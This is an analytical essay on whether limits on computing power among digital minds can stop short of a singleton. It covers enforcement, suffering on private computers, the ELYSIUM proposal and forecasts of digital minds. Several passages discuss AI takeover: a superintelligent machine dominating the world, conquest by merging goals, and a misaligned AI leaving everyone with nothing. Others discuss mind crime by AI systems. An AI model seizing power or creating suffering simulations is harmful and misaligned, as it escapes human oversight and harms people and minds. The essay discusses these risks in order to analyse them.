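# Whether a good long-run future needs global limits on computing power, short of a singleton

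## The claim about computing power and the long run

Computing power, the capacity to run computations, depends on hardware and energy. Some philosophers and futurists expect that minds running on computers will one day do most of the world's work and perhaps make up most of its population. Computing power would then be the main thing that anyone competes for. If many independent agents each held a vast amount of it, with no authority above them, some might create suffering, some might use up shared resources in races against one another, and some might exploit minds that they own and can copy at will. One proposed remedy is a global limit, a rule on the use of computing power that binds every agent able to affect the others. Writers disagree about whether such a limit would need a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest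 level.

A few comments under a blog post contain the disagreement in miniature. Jeff Kaufman's *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013) went up in May of that year, and also appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong as "The Impact of Whole Brain Emulation". Readers there began to argue about whether a society of people running on computers would want rules against copying oneself without end. One commenter thought that competing agents would use all the computing power there was. If running many small copies were the most efficient use, they would run many small copies, and nothing short of a very powerful singleton could stop them. Another saw no reason why a society of such agents could not outlaw something and stop any single agent from doing it. On this view laws would probably be enough. (The two sides went on to argue about inspecting hardware and deterring violations.)

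*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) draws the same distinction thirteen years later. It contrasts a singleton that can redistribute resources however its programming dictates with a world of many independent agents, most of them AI systems, that trade peacefully under governments, law and property rights. The essay further divides the plural case into an oligopoly of a few competing AIs and a "fully diluted" world with an almost infinite number of them.

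### Minds that run on computers

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and whose welfare may matter morally. Much of the older literature focuses on whole brain emulation, which Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, describes as one-to-one modelling of the function of an entire brain. A machine scans the brain, and researchers decode its circuitry to produce a simulation that a computer can run, with a real or virtual body attached. Sandberg considered this far beyond the capabilities of the time. Digital minds could also be AI systems, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. The distinction matters little here, because both kinds of mind are software and the problem comes from what people can do with software.

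Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run them, and that manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it. Population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. The copies also need no upbringing, so an owner who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a mature copy of the newest version.

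Kaufman at first thought of backups as a modest convenience, but came to think they were more useful than that. Someone with a saved copy of a person can restart it repeatedly, with different information each time. They can save the person at their intellectual best and give that version an hour with each new problem. They can also run a controlled trial in which the treatment and control groups are copies of the same person.

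Speed is also for sale. Processors tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people do, given enough hardware. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* sets out how the economist Robin Hanson reasons about the price. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power but about the same amount of memory. Write *c* for the yearly cost of computing at human speed, *m* for the yearly cost of memory, and *s* for speed as a multiple of the human rate. A calendar year then costs *cs* + *m*, and a year of experienced life costs *c* + *m*/*s*. So money buys life rather directly. A rich mind can fit more years into each calendar year, and a poor one can slow down instead of stopping, although slowing down saves less and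 less once memory makes up most of the bill. (The formula is too simple at the top end. Shulman and Bostrom expect each further gain in speed to cost more as hardware nears the limits of technology.)

Privacy is another concern. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* imagines a rule that lets server owners run anything they like, including digital copies of anyone. People might copy themselves, experiment on the copies, force them to work, or release them publicly so that any server owner could make and abuse more. The victims could not escape, because whoever controls a digital person's virtual surroundings controls what that person experiences. Someone with better intentions could use the same control to protect digital people from disease, violence and poverty.

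This matters morally only if digital minds have some kind of welfare. Shulman and Bostrom assume that an AI with the right architecture could be conscious, and note that on some accounts a being can have moral status without consciousness.

### Land, labour and living space

Cold Takes observes that a digital person in decent surroundings could be free of every material need except computing. The argument about limits depends mostly on this remaining need.

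In a human economy, land, labour and housing are different things with different markets. A farmer who buys a second field still has to find workers, and they need somewhere to live. Among digital minds, hardware and the energy to run it would serve all three purposes. They resemble land because physical resources limit the supply and the holders can charge others for access. They amount to labour because a worker is a program, so anyone with a good worker on file and spare hardware can run another copy. They are also living space, because a digital mind needs them to run.

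A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, argued that the available computing power would limit the size of an economy of digital agents. Once energy and physical resources stop growing, the economy can grow only through more efficient hardware, and the commenter thought that even 2% growth a year for a century might be too much to hope for. That rate would multiply output about sevenfold. A population of copies could grow sevenfold in an afternoon if there were enough hardware, so it would very soon reach the limit of what the hardware could run.

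The stakes per unit of hardware would also be high. Shulman and Bostrom offer a hypothetical case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, or 120 times as much life. In such a world, anyone who seized, wasted or hoarded computing power would take away the means to support many possible lives. A limit on computing power would therefore have broader effects than a limit on any one resource today, regulating property, employment and population at once.

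### Three harms

People who argue for a global limit point to three harms. Writers often treat these harms as one, but they require different evidence and perhaps different rules.

*Suffering* is bad experience in the minds themselves, whatever its cause. It includes mind crime, which is creating and mistreating morally significant minds inside a computation, as well as misery that nobody intended. Shulman and Bostrom think it possible, though speculative, that engineered minds could feel bliss or misery outside the human range.

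*Waste* is the loss of resources that could have benefited someone. If two powers each spend half of their computing power trying to get ahead of the other and finish level, they have wasted that half. The loss is the difference between what they end up with and what they could have had if they had agreed not to race.

*Exploitation* is taking unfair advantage of someone in a weak position, and copying makes it easy to create minds in weak positions. Shulman and Bostrom describe what might happen if firms keep producing minds and hardware until a mind's wage equals the cost of making one more. Wages would fall towards the cost of running a machine, which might be too little to support humans or older digital minds. Owners would have a reason to erase those older minds often and use the hardware for more productive ones. The result could be a very large number of short lives, even though these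 minds would start as adults and could have lived much longer.

Each harm can occur without the others. Someone who torments a simulated person for amusement causes suffering but gets no work out of that person. An owner can exploit a worker without making it suffer by designing it to be cheerful, paying it no more than its running costs and deleting it when the next version comes out. A race to grab distant stars with mindless probes is wasteful but involves no suffering or exploitation, so a ban on cruelty would not affect it.

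### What "stable" and "long run" mean

In the LessWrong exchange, the side arguing for a singleton eventually made the weaker claim that a singleton was not strictly required but seemed to be the only stable solution. The other side replied that a society can be stable without catching every offender. The two sides may have meant slightly different things by "stable".

Here, an arrangement is stable if the agents living under it, each pursuing its own aims with the means it has, do not bring it down. It must also survive ordinary shocks, such as a new weapon or a change in who is strongest. Violations can occur in a stable arrangement, provided they stay rare or small enough not to undo it. Even a cruel order might be very stable. Stability also differs from lock-in, in which a value, rule or institution becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time, because the members of a stable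 order may still be able to amend it by agreement.

In this debate, "long run" has no fixed date. It refers to the period after digital minds have taken over most economic activity, which could last as long as there is energy to run them. Cold Takes describes a possible future in which an extremely large population lives on computers spread through the galaxy and beyond. Calendar time understates how long this period would be for minds that run faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a century contains 100,000 years of experience, about twenty times the length of recorded history. A rule meant to last that century would have to withstand all the politics, invention and scheming that take place in it.

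### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case for a global limit that stops short of a singleton runs as follows.

1. Without a global limit, at least one of the three harms will be large.
2. Restraint, defence, trade and local law will not prevent it.
3. A limited global rule could prevent it, and could last without becoming a singleton.
4. The dangers of the rule are smaller than the harms it prevents.

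Therefore the world should have such a rule.

Premise 1 concerns how a multipolar world (several independent powers, no authority above them) tends to develop if nothing in particular holds it back. Premise 2 rules out the milder things that might hold it back: agents might choose not to do harm (restraint), make their holdings not worth seizing, bargain with one another, or each keep order at home.

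Any one of the four premises could be false while the other three hold. Premise 1 fails if the agents of the far future don't enjoy cruelty, have no reason to race, and want to treat their copies well. In that case, it doesn't matter how weak restraint or local law would have been against a real threat. If the threat is real but milder remedies deal with it, premise 2 fails, and a global rule is unnecessary even if it would be workable and safe.

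The LessWrong comment defending law could apply to either of two premises, depending on what "a society of laws" means. If it means many separate legal orders, each covering its own territory, the comment contradicts premise 2. If it means one body of law that binds everyone who can affect anyone else, that law is already a global limit, and the comment supports premise 3.

Premise 3 claims that the rule would work, last and stay limited, and it fails if any of these is false. The rule might not reach what agents do on their own machines. It might work for a while and then collapse when some power outgrows it. Or it might work and last only because the body that enforces it has grown so strong that it has become a singleton. Premise 4 can fail even if premise 3 holds. Inspectors might use their access to spy on rivals and extort them, or the rule might permanently entrench a mistaken view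 of which minds count.

Someone can also accept premises 1 and 2 and still want something other than a limited rule. Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" is an example. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary in *Economic consequences of AGI*, Bostrom imagines a society of emulations living at subsistence level, where more efficient beings that lack human culture outcompete those that still spend resources on it. Everything that people care about would eventually disappear, and he proposes that only a singleton could control things strictly enough to prevent this. The harm he fears is a loss of culture, which is not quite any of the three above. But a reader who fears suffering or waste, and doubts that a limited rule could last, may reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning.

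Another reader with the same doubts may fear a singleton more than the harms, and so prefer no limit. A reader who thinks the limited rule would work but rejects premise 4 may also prefer no limit. Even all four premises together do not quite exclude a singleton, because premise 4 is a comparison of the rule with the harms it prevents, not with a singleton. A defender of the limited rule has to add that a singleton would be more dangerous than the rule or would achieve no more.

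## What a singleton is and what falls short of one

Whether global limits on computing power can stop short of a singleton depends on what counts as a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

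A singleton's domain is everything within its reach. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were close enough to affect it. A global limit on computing power would likewise cover only the Earth.

### Bostrom's examples

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also mentions a human mind uploaded to a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world.

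In other examples of a singleton, nobody is in charge. For instance, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept fundamentally the same values. Those values and everyone who held them would then form an "agency" in Bostrom's broad sense.

Bostrom also imagines a self-enforcing moral code that requires its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can check on one another well enough, outsiders do better by joining, so self-interest could bring in the rest. He says the code makes a singleton only if it prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across all of society.

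None of these orders has to be uniform. Like a liberal democracy, a singleton could contain many different agents pursuing their own goals, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it does. The LessWrong wiki entry *Singleton* also notes that a singleton need not micromanage its domain, but adds that one might wipe out the civilisation it came to rule.

Bostrom's examples of singletons can all solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He lists arms races, a race to colonise space, seizures of vast resources by whoever gets a decisive technological lead, and evolution towards outcomes that nobody wants. Waste fits this list well, but suffering fits less well, because someone who torments simulated people for pleasure isn't trapped in a race and may not want an agreement to stop. A rule against such torment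 therefore has to bind people who would never agree to it.

### World government

*Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of a single world government, treats "singleton" and "world government" as equivalent terms. Bostrom regards a world government in the ordinary sense as only one kind of singleton.

A definition of government makes the difference clearer. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as a body that successfully claims a "monopoly of legitimate physical violence within a particular territory". Assadi extends the territory to any place in space that humans or their successors control, so a world government has a monopoly on the legitimate use of force over all of civilisation. It could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but have bad long-run effects.

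A singleton can exist without a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. If everyone's values converged, no institution would need to claim a right to use force. A superintelligent machine might have overwhelming force without anyone accepting its use as legitimate.

A world government can also fail to be a singleton. Under Weber's definition, a state must successfully claim a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, but it need not be able to defeat every future challenge. Many governments have held that monopoly and then lost it to a coup or a civil war. A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, must be able to prevent such losses.

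Other writers use the word more narrowly than Bostrom does. *Paths to singleton*, an attempt to map how advanced AI might concentrate power, defines a singleton as a single superintelligent agent that controls everything, and treats singletons as always stable. Bostrom says only that a singleton *might* be perpetually stable, for instance if surveillance and mind control let it head off internal challenges. It is easy for a limit on computing power to fall short of a singleton in the narrow sense, but much harder in Bostrom's.

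### The almost invisible enforcer

Bostrom counts a superintelligent machine as a singleton even if it enforces only "certain background conditions", such as security, and leaves everything else alone. He suggests that such a machine could rule so lightly that the people living under it would hardly ever detect it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to limit computing power without a singleton, because a body that enforces only that limit looks a lot like this machine.

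There is an argument that only a singleton could enforce a fully effective limit on computing power. Such a limit must survive every attempt to evade, break or abolish it, so its enforcer must be able to prevent any threat to itself. Among digital minds, computing power serves as land, labour and living space, so whoever controls its use controls a major feature of the domain. The enforcer therefore has both of the powers that define a singleton for Bostrom.

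One answer is to accept this and say that "short of a singleton" is an empty phrase. On this view, people who ask for such a limit want a mild singleton and should say so, and the question becomes which singleton to build and how to keep it mild. An advantage of this answer is that defenders of a limit could no longer assume an enforcer strong enough to defeat anyone and then describe it as a modest inspectorate when critics ask about abuse.

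The other answer is that the phrase marks real differences of degree. I think this is better, although accepting it means giving up the idea of a *fully* effective limit.

Bostrom holds that every singleton can solve global coordination problems, but that doesn't make everything that solves one a singleton. As a counterexample, Assadi cites the campaign in which states successfully limited CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, with no authority above them.

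The argument also treats the power to prevent threats as all or nothing. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on a personal blog, questions whether any agency could have that power in full. Some threats may be inevitable, meaning that they eventually eliminate an agency whatever it does, even if it can delay them. Taken literally, then, Bostrom's definition might apply to nothing. A more usable reading compares an agency's strength with that of its possible challengers, which is a matter of degree.

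A toy model shows how an enforcer's power can vary by degree. Suppose that *n* members each have strength *p*, the enforcer has strength *e*, strengths add up, and the stronger side wins. If *k* members rebel and the others defend the limit, the rebels win when *kp* > *e* + (*n* − *k*)*p*, or *k* > *n*/2 + *e*/(2*p*). With ten members and no separate enforcer, six rebels are enough to win. If the enforcer is three times as strong as a single member, it takes seven. If the enforcer is stronger than all ten together, no rebellion can succeed, and the enforcer has the supremacy of a singleton. Real members might stay neutral or switch sides, so the numbers mean little. But there is a wide range between no enforcer and an unbeatable one in which the limit can be enforced against any single member but not against all of them together.

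People have built arrangements at the bottom of this range. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who agreed in the 1970s to limit the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved one spot over each day. The fishers did all the monitoring and enforcement themselves.

Bostrom's work seems to leave room for such differences. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary of a paper he wrote with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, lists a singleton, intensive global surveillance and the thorough suppression of dangerous information as alternative means of stabilising the world. Even someone who calls every effective limit a singleton would care whether it was a world dictatorship or a machine that only keeps the peace. Bostrom wanted one broad term because species that can solve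 global coordination problems may develop very differently from those that cannot, but comparing the dangers of particular arrangements requires finer distinctions.

### Four tests

An arrangement can come close to being a singleton, or fall short of it, in scope, supremacy, permanence and agency. All four concern what the arrangement is able to do rather than what it does. The almost invisible machine could do more at any time, and does very little only because it chooses to.

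Scope is the range of matters that the arrangement can decide. A body that can rule only on nuclear fuel has a narrow scope, and a world republic has a wide one. Scope is harder to judge for rules about computing power, because they differ so much in reach. A ban on torturing simulated people and a cap on how much hardware anyone may run each cover "one matter", but the ban leaves nearly every other choice open, while the cap would settle a great deal. It is better to judge scope by how many choices a rule leaves to the arrangement's members than by how many subjects it names.

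An arrangement is supreme if its members, even acting together, could not overrule it as separate powers, using weapons, hardware or wealth that they hold outside it. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a singleton even though its citizens can vote out its government. This fits the test, because citizens act as part of the republic when they vote.

Permanence depends on whether the members can repeal the rule. Bostrom's definition doesn't require a singleton to last forever, and Assadi notes that even a world government that dissolved after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can still support life. But permanence often goes along with supremacy, because an agency that can prevent every threat to its existence can stay in power for as long as it likes. If a rule is permanent but no agency is supreme, the result is lock-in without a singleton.

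According to the entry on singletons at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, humanity would have to behave roughly like a coherent agent to constitute a singleton. A body that decides what the world's computers should be *for* is an agent because it pursues goals, while a device that cuts the power to any computer above a certain size only applies a rule. Most enforcers would fall somewhere in between, because rules need interpretation. An inspector who must judge whether a simulated mind is suffering has more discretion than one who reads an electricity meter.

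### Hard cases

The table applies the tests to some actual and imagined arrangements. It treats the Articles of Confederation as if they covered the whole world.

| Arrangement | Scope | Can members together overrule it? | Can members repeal it? | Goals or a rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Mostly applies rules | Far short |
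| Montreal Protocol | Ozone-damaging chemicals | Yes | Yes | A rule | Far short |
| Articles of Confederation | War, diplomacy and disputes between states | Yes | Yes, in practice | Some shared goals | Short |
| Universal code with a few prohibitions | Narrow | Yes, if enough abandon it at once | With difficulty | A rule | Short |
| Universal code that directs all of society | Wide | Only by ceasing to share it | With difficulty | Goals | Singleton |
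| Several superintelligent hosts with the same rules | Use of their hardware | Hosts can, tenants cannot | Hosts can, tenants cannot | Each host has its own goals | Short, unless the hosts act as one |
| Almost invisible machine | As wide as it chooses | No | Only if it consents | Goals | Singleton |

The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries use civilian nuclear power, and Assadi notes that it withholds this help from any country it finds to be seeking nuclear weapons in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency cannot use force against a state that defies it. North Korea left the agency in 1994 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The agency's rules therefore fall well short of a singleton, but they also fall short of a global limit, because they failed to bind an agent able to affect the others.

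Assadi thinks that global bodies of this kind would become a world government if they could enforce their decisions directly. That seems too strong, because an agency that could dismantle any illegal enrichment plant, but had no other power, would not have a monopoly on force as long as its members kept their armies. His underlying worry is still reasonable, because to dismantle a plant that a great power wanted to keep, the agency would need either great strength of its own or the support of other great powers. It would stay clearly subordinate to its members only if it relied on that support.

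The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which states phased out CFCs, shows that a rule with worldwide effect doesn't always need a strong enforcer. But it is weak evidence about computing power, because manufacturers could switch to substitutes and no state could hope to dominate its neighbours by keeping CFCs.

Assadi's borderline case is the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. Weber held that other organisations may use violence only as far as the state permits, and Assadi finds it unclear whether the country was one state or many by that standard. A worldwide version would more clearly not be a singleton. Congress could not levy taxes, a power Bostrom includes in a singleton's control of its domain, and had to ask the states for money. The states also kept their own militias. On paper, the Articles were very hard to repeal, since they declared the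 union perpetual and required every state to agree to any amendment. The states nevertheless replaced them within a decade, under a constitution that needed the consent of only nine of the thirteen to take effect. The permanence test therefore has to be based on what members can actually do, regardless of the written terms.

A universal moral code may or may not be a singleton, depending on what it requires. A code with only the rule "do not torment digital minds, and do not trade with anyone who does" would bind everyone and enforce itself, but it would not be a singleton by Bostrom's own condition, because it would not steer society towards any goal. This example is probably the best reply to the claim that "short of a singleton" is empty, because it relies on his own definition. Such a code might still be very hard to get rid of, since anyone who abandoned it alone would lose their trading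 partners. The same mechanism would produce a singleton if the code prescribed what everyone should build and work towards.

Superintelligent hosts are the hardest case to classify. Suppose a handful of them own all the hardware, run everyone else's computations on it, and enforce identical rules. A tenant who dislikes the rules gains nothing by moving to another host, and all the tenants together could not overturn the rules. The hosts are in effect one government to their tenants, but they are still separate powers, because any host that broke the rules would have to contend with the other hosts.

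Whether hosts with identical rules count as one agency depends on their goals. *Paths to singleton* assumes that agents with the same utility function, meaning the same ranking of outcomes, will coordinate well enough to count as one agent. Agents can follow the same rules and still rank outcomes differently, just as two rival shops can follow the same fire code. The essay also accepts that agents in a multipolar world can jointly police those that seize resources by force. But it describes how separate agents could become one. A conqueror might win a surrender by rewriting its own goals to give weight to those of the agent it absorbs. If that agent held 30% of their combined resources, the conqueror might commit to spending up to 30% on the other's aims. Hosts that merged their goals in this way would be a singleton, even if their rules and their tenants' daily lives stayed the same.

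Supremacy matters most, because an enforcer that nobody can stop can widen a narrow mandate and ignore a vote to repeal it. An enforcer that its members can overrule together avoids this danger, but the limit will fail if enough of the powerful members want it to.

### The working definition

From here on, this report uses "singleton" in Bostrom's sense, where the power to prevent threats means being strong enough to prevail over all other agents combined. A global limit falls short of a singleton if it meets two conditions. First, it holds against any one agent or small coalition, but independent agents with different goals keep enough power of their own to overrule or repeal it together. Second, its enforcer cannot use its position to decide matters outside the limit.

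## Suffering created on privately controlled computers

People who own computers today can run almost any program on them. If computing power becomes far cheaper and some programs are digital minds, the same freedom will let owners do almost anything to those minds in secret, and some owners will be cruel. Some writers conclude that a world with plentiful, unsupervised computing power would very probably contain extreme suffering, perhaps more than in all of history.

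Spreading computing power among more owners can make some cruelty almost certain without raising the expected amount. Suppose that ten billion people own equal shares of the world's computing power, and that one in a million would devote their whole share to tormenting digital minds. About 10,000 people would then do so, using a millionth of all computing power between them. Now suppose that only a thousand owners hold everything, and that each is just as likely to be cruel. There is only about a one in a thousand chance that any of them is, but a cruel owner would control a thousandth of the total, enough for torment on a far larger scale. The expected amount of torment is the same in both cases. It matters more for the argument that, with ten billion owners, nobody has the power to inspect 10,000 private computers and stop the torment.

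### Cruelty, indifference and threats

Anyone who wants to torture an animal in private can probably already get away with it. But an animal's body limits how much pain it can feel, and death ends the pain. A computer's owner could restart a digital mind after each death, run it at high speed, or redesign it to feel worse pain than any animal can.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, oppose creating suffering digital minds for entertainment. They would allow happy digital actors to play characters in pain, and would also accept systems that imitate suffering without feeling anything, if such systems are possible. Substitutes like these might satisfy many people with violent tastes, though presumably not someone who wants the victim to be real. (Acting brings its own complication. A digital actor who becomes absorbed in a part might generate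 an inner model of the character that is detailed enough to suffer, while the actor feels fine.)

The suffering character inside the actor is a victim of mind crime. EA Forum's *Mind crime* describes this as a way for AI systems to go wrong. Human owners can commit it too, and it doesn't require intent to harm. An AI system trying to predict how someone would react to the death of a child might simulate that person in detail, including their grief, and then discard the simulation. Bostrom and Shulman think regulators may therefore need to monitor and restrict harms that occur entirely within an AI's private thoughts.

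Indifference could cause suffering in many other ways. A biologist might evolve animals in a simulation that includes predators and parasites, because real evolution had them. A firm might test a thousand versions of a mind under stress and keep the one that copes best. The tests might cause suffering even if deleting the other 999 doesn't. Farmers already keep billions of chickens in poor conditions, and hardly any do so because they enjoy the birds' distress. Indifference can do more harm than cruelty because it requires only an ordinary motive, such as saving money, and a belief that the victims don't matter.

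Agents who don't enjoy cruelty usually have a reason not to use computing power for torment, since they could use it for something else. Extortion is an exception. Someone who steals a copy of a brain emulation could threaten to torment it unless the original's parents pay. The extortionist can easily make the threat worse, by running more copies or running one for longer, until paying seems the lesser evil.

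If the parents pay, the copy may never suffer. If they refuse, the extortionist may carry out the threat so that the next target will take it seriously. A firm policy of never paying would make threats pointless, but only if extortionists know about the policy and believe it. The easiest people to threaten may be those who care most about suffering in general, because an extortionist could threaten to make newly created strangers suffer and wouldn't need a copy of anyone they love.

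### How many minds one owner could run

The amount of suffering one owner could cause depends on energy. An advocate of the argument claimed in a forum post that a small local computing cluster could run 10^15 human-years of experience per second. The advocate later withdrew this figure as unlikely and suggested about 10^-3 human-years per second for a football field of solar panels, which is lower by a factor of 10^18.

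The revised figure is easy to check, assuming that a digital mind can run at human speed on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. A football pitch covers about 7,000 square metres. In bright sunlight, solar panels that are 20% efficient would produce about 200 watts per square metre, or 1.4 megawatts across the pitch.

- Minds running at once: 1,400,000 ÷ 20 = 70,000.
- Experience per second: 70,000 seconds, or 70,000 ÷ (3.2 × 10^7) ≈ 2 × 10^-3 human-years.

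The revised figure is therefore about right. (Nights and clouds would reduce the average to roughly a fifth of this.)

On the same assumptions, 10^15 human-years per second means about 3 × 10^22 minds running at once, which would take about 6 × 10^23 watts. The "small cluster" would use nearly 0.2% of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts, or more than three million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Hardware may become much more efficient than the brain, but even a millionfold improvement would give the football field only 2,000 human-years per second, still 500 billion times too low. Running minds faster would not help, because power use rises in step with speed.

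The post also compared the cluster with all the chickens in history, whose lives it put at about 10^12 chicken-hours. That estimate is far too low. Roughly 25 billion chickens are alive now, and they live through 10^12 chicken-hours every 40 hours. A single year of modern farming comes to about 2 × 10^14 chicken-hours, so the historical total must be thousands of times higher than the post's estimate.

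Both mistakes make digital suffering look larger relative to existing suffering, but the comparison is still striking with better numbers. Chickens have about 1/400 as many neurons as humans. If power use is proportional to neuron count, a digital chicken would run on 0.05 watts, and one large 1.25-gigawatt power station could run as many digital chickens as there are chickens alive today.

These estimates depend on the assumption that a digital mind uses 20 watts. If it needs 2 kilowatts, the football field can run only 700 minds. At 20 watts, a year of human experience takes about 175 kilowatt-hours, which would cost less than $20 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting the hardware. One rich sadist could then torment as many digital minds as a large town has people, but not more than the number of people who have ever lived. An operation of that size would be hard to hide from anyone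 who monitors electricity use, but a single victim would be easy to hide because it would use less power than an old-fashioned light bulb.

### Private hells and the ELYSIUM Proposal

Dividing the world's computing power among owners and letting each do as they like with their share would protect owners from one another, but it would not protect the minds inside their computers. Such a mind may count as the owner's property, and it cannot leave or call for help. A law could give digital minds ownership of themselves, which would make tormenting them illegal, but someone would still have to find out about the abuse and intervene. Outsiders could also pay an owner to stop, but that would give other people a reason to create suffering and wait for an offer.

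In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) imagines a generous version of this arrangement in which every person gets a separate utopia. An AI system called an Advocate represents each person and builds their utopia around their extrapolated volition, which is roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Roko includes baseline rules such as "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it", as well as rules against using a utopia as a weapon, so the critics' objection that such a scheme permits hells on private land isn't quite fair. But by including these rules, Roko accepts that property rights are not enough. The rules apply inside every utopia whatever its owner wants, so they amount to a global limit.

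Thomas Cederborg, replying to Roko, argues that these rules would not protect people even with perfect enforcement. In his example, Bob wishes nobody harm but thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's Advocate isn't allowed to torture anyone, and any mind it creates must enthusiastically consent to its creation. So it designs OldSteve, a person Steve might have become. OldSteve consents because he believes he has a duty to exist. He then suffers horribly because of how his mind works, although nobody does anything to him. The Advocate can make many slightly different versions of him and keep them alive for a long time. Steve would be horrified, but he might never find out, because a test for torture would detect nothing.

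Roko answered that the AI systems enforcing the rules need not be weaker than the Advocates. That doesn't meet the objection, since Cederborg had already assumed perfect enforcement and was objecting to the content of the rules. Roko also proposed a "cosmic block" that would prevent Bob's Advocate from knowing that Steve exists. This might protect Steve, but as Roko recognises, an Advocate could still invent new people and harm them just mildly enough to stay within the rules. Roko concludes that there is no neat boundary, and that the best available test is informed consent, perhaps backed by a check on how much of a mind's existence is miserable.

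Bostrom and Shulman rely less on consent. They think creators should avoid making minds that will probably be miserable, even if those minds would endorse their own existence, partly because a designer can build in that endorsement. Their principle would cover OldSteve, but an inspector would have to judge how a mind feels, which is more intrusive than checking whether it agreed to exist.

Roko suggested another way to stop unwanted computations, using a kind of simulated war. If one person spends resources on a computation, anyone else can prevent it by giving up the same amount, and both amounts are destroyed. Because opponents destroy their resources instead of handing them over, nobody can profit by threatening to create suffering unless paid. If sadists control a millionth of all resources, everyone else can stop them by destroying another millionth.

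Cederborg points out that people could use this mechanism against any computation, including someone's entire life. Ten people with modest needs could each give up 90% of their holdings and together destroy everything owned by nine others with equal holdings, because 10 × 0.9 = 9. The ten would lose little that they care about, and the nine would die. A majority of 55% could do the same to the other 45%, giving up 45% of all resources to destroy the minority's 45% and keeping the remaining 10%. In either case, the larger group could instead threaten to do this unless its victims change how they live, so the mechanism creates a new kind of extortion while removing another.

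A narrower mechanism that worked only against torture would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide what counts as torture, which again requires a baseline rule and an authority to interpret it. Bostrom and Shulman accept this. They think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers, and they compare the protection needed to services that guard against child abuse. The comparison is useful because most societies let child protection workers intervene in private homes without treating every home as public property.

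ELYSIUM also assumes that people will still own things. *On Owning Galaxies* says the survival of something like property rights is one of many possible scenarios, because a misaligned AI, one that doesn't share its makers' aims, would leave everyone with nothing.

### Forecasts of digital minds and their welfare

The argument holds only if digital minds exist and can feel. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people about this in February and March 2025. The sample included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those with at least roughly a typical human's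 capacity for welfare.

The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create them, with a 20% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Many participants also expected the number of digital minds to grow quickly. The median estimate was that within five years of the first one, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

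These figures are probably too high to represent expert opinion in general. Caviola and Saad recruited participants through research groups on digital minds and organisations concerned with AI safety and policy, and they warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The participants' reasons may be more useful than the percentages.

The survey also asked whether the welfare of all digital minds would be positive or negative overall ten years after the first one appeared, assuming that the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral, the median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4. About 20% of those who answered expected welfare to be negative overall. Optimists thought that developers might design digital minds to be happy, that happy minds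 might work or sell better, and that the minds might be able to modify themselves to avoid bad experiences. Pessimists expected developers to care about usefulness and neglect welfare, and some thought that training itself could be painful.

Few of these reasons involve sadism. Participants also expected companies to produce most digital minds. The median estimates were 65% for companies, 5% for open-source developers and 3% for a category that included private individuals. This suggests that indifference inside large firms could matter more than cruelty by individuals at home, at least in the first decade. But the question did not cover who controls digital minds after they are produced, and some participants expected copying, including by users, to become the main way of making more.

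*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050 as plausible figures, though its 95% confidence interval spans several orders of magnitude. Shiller used one method that adds up demand for particular products, such as virtual friends and AI employees, and another that projects the supply of suitable chips and estimates what share might run digital minds.

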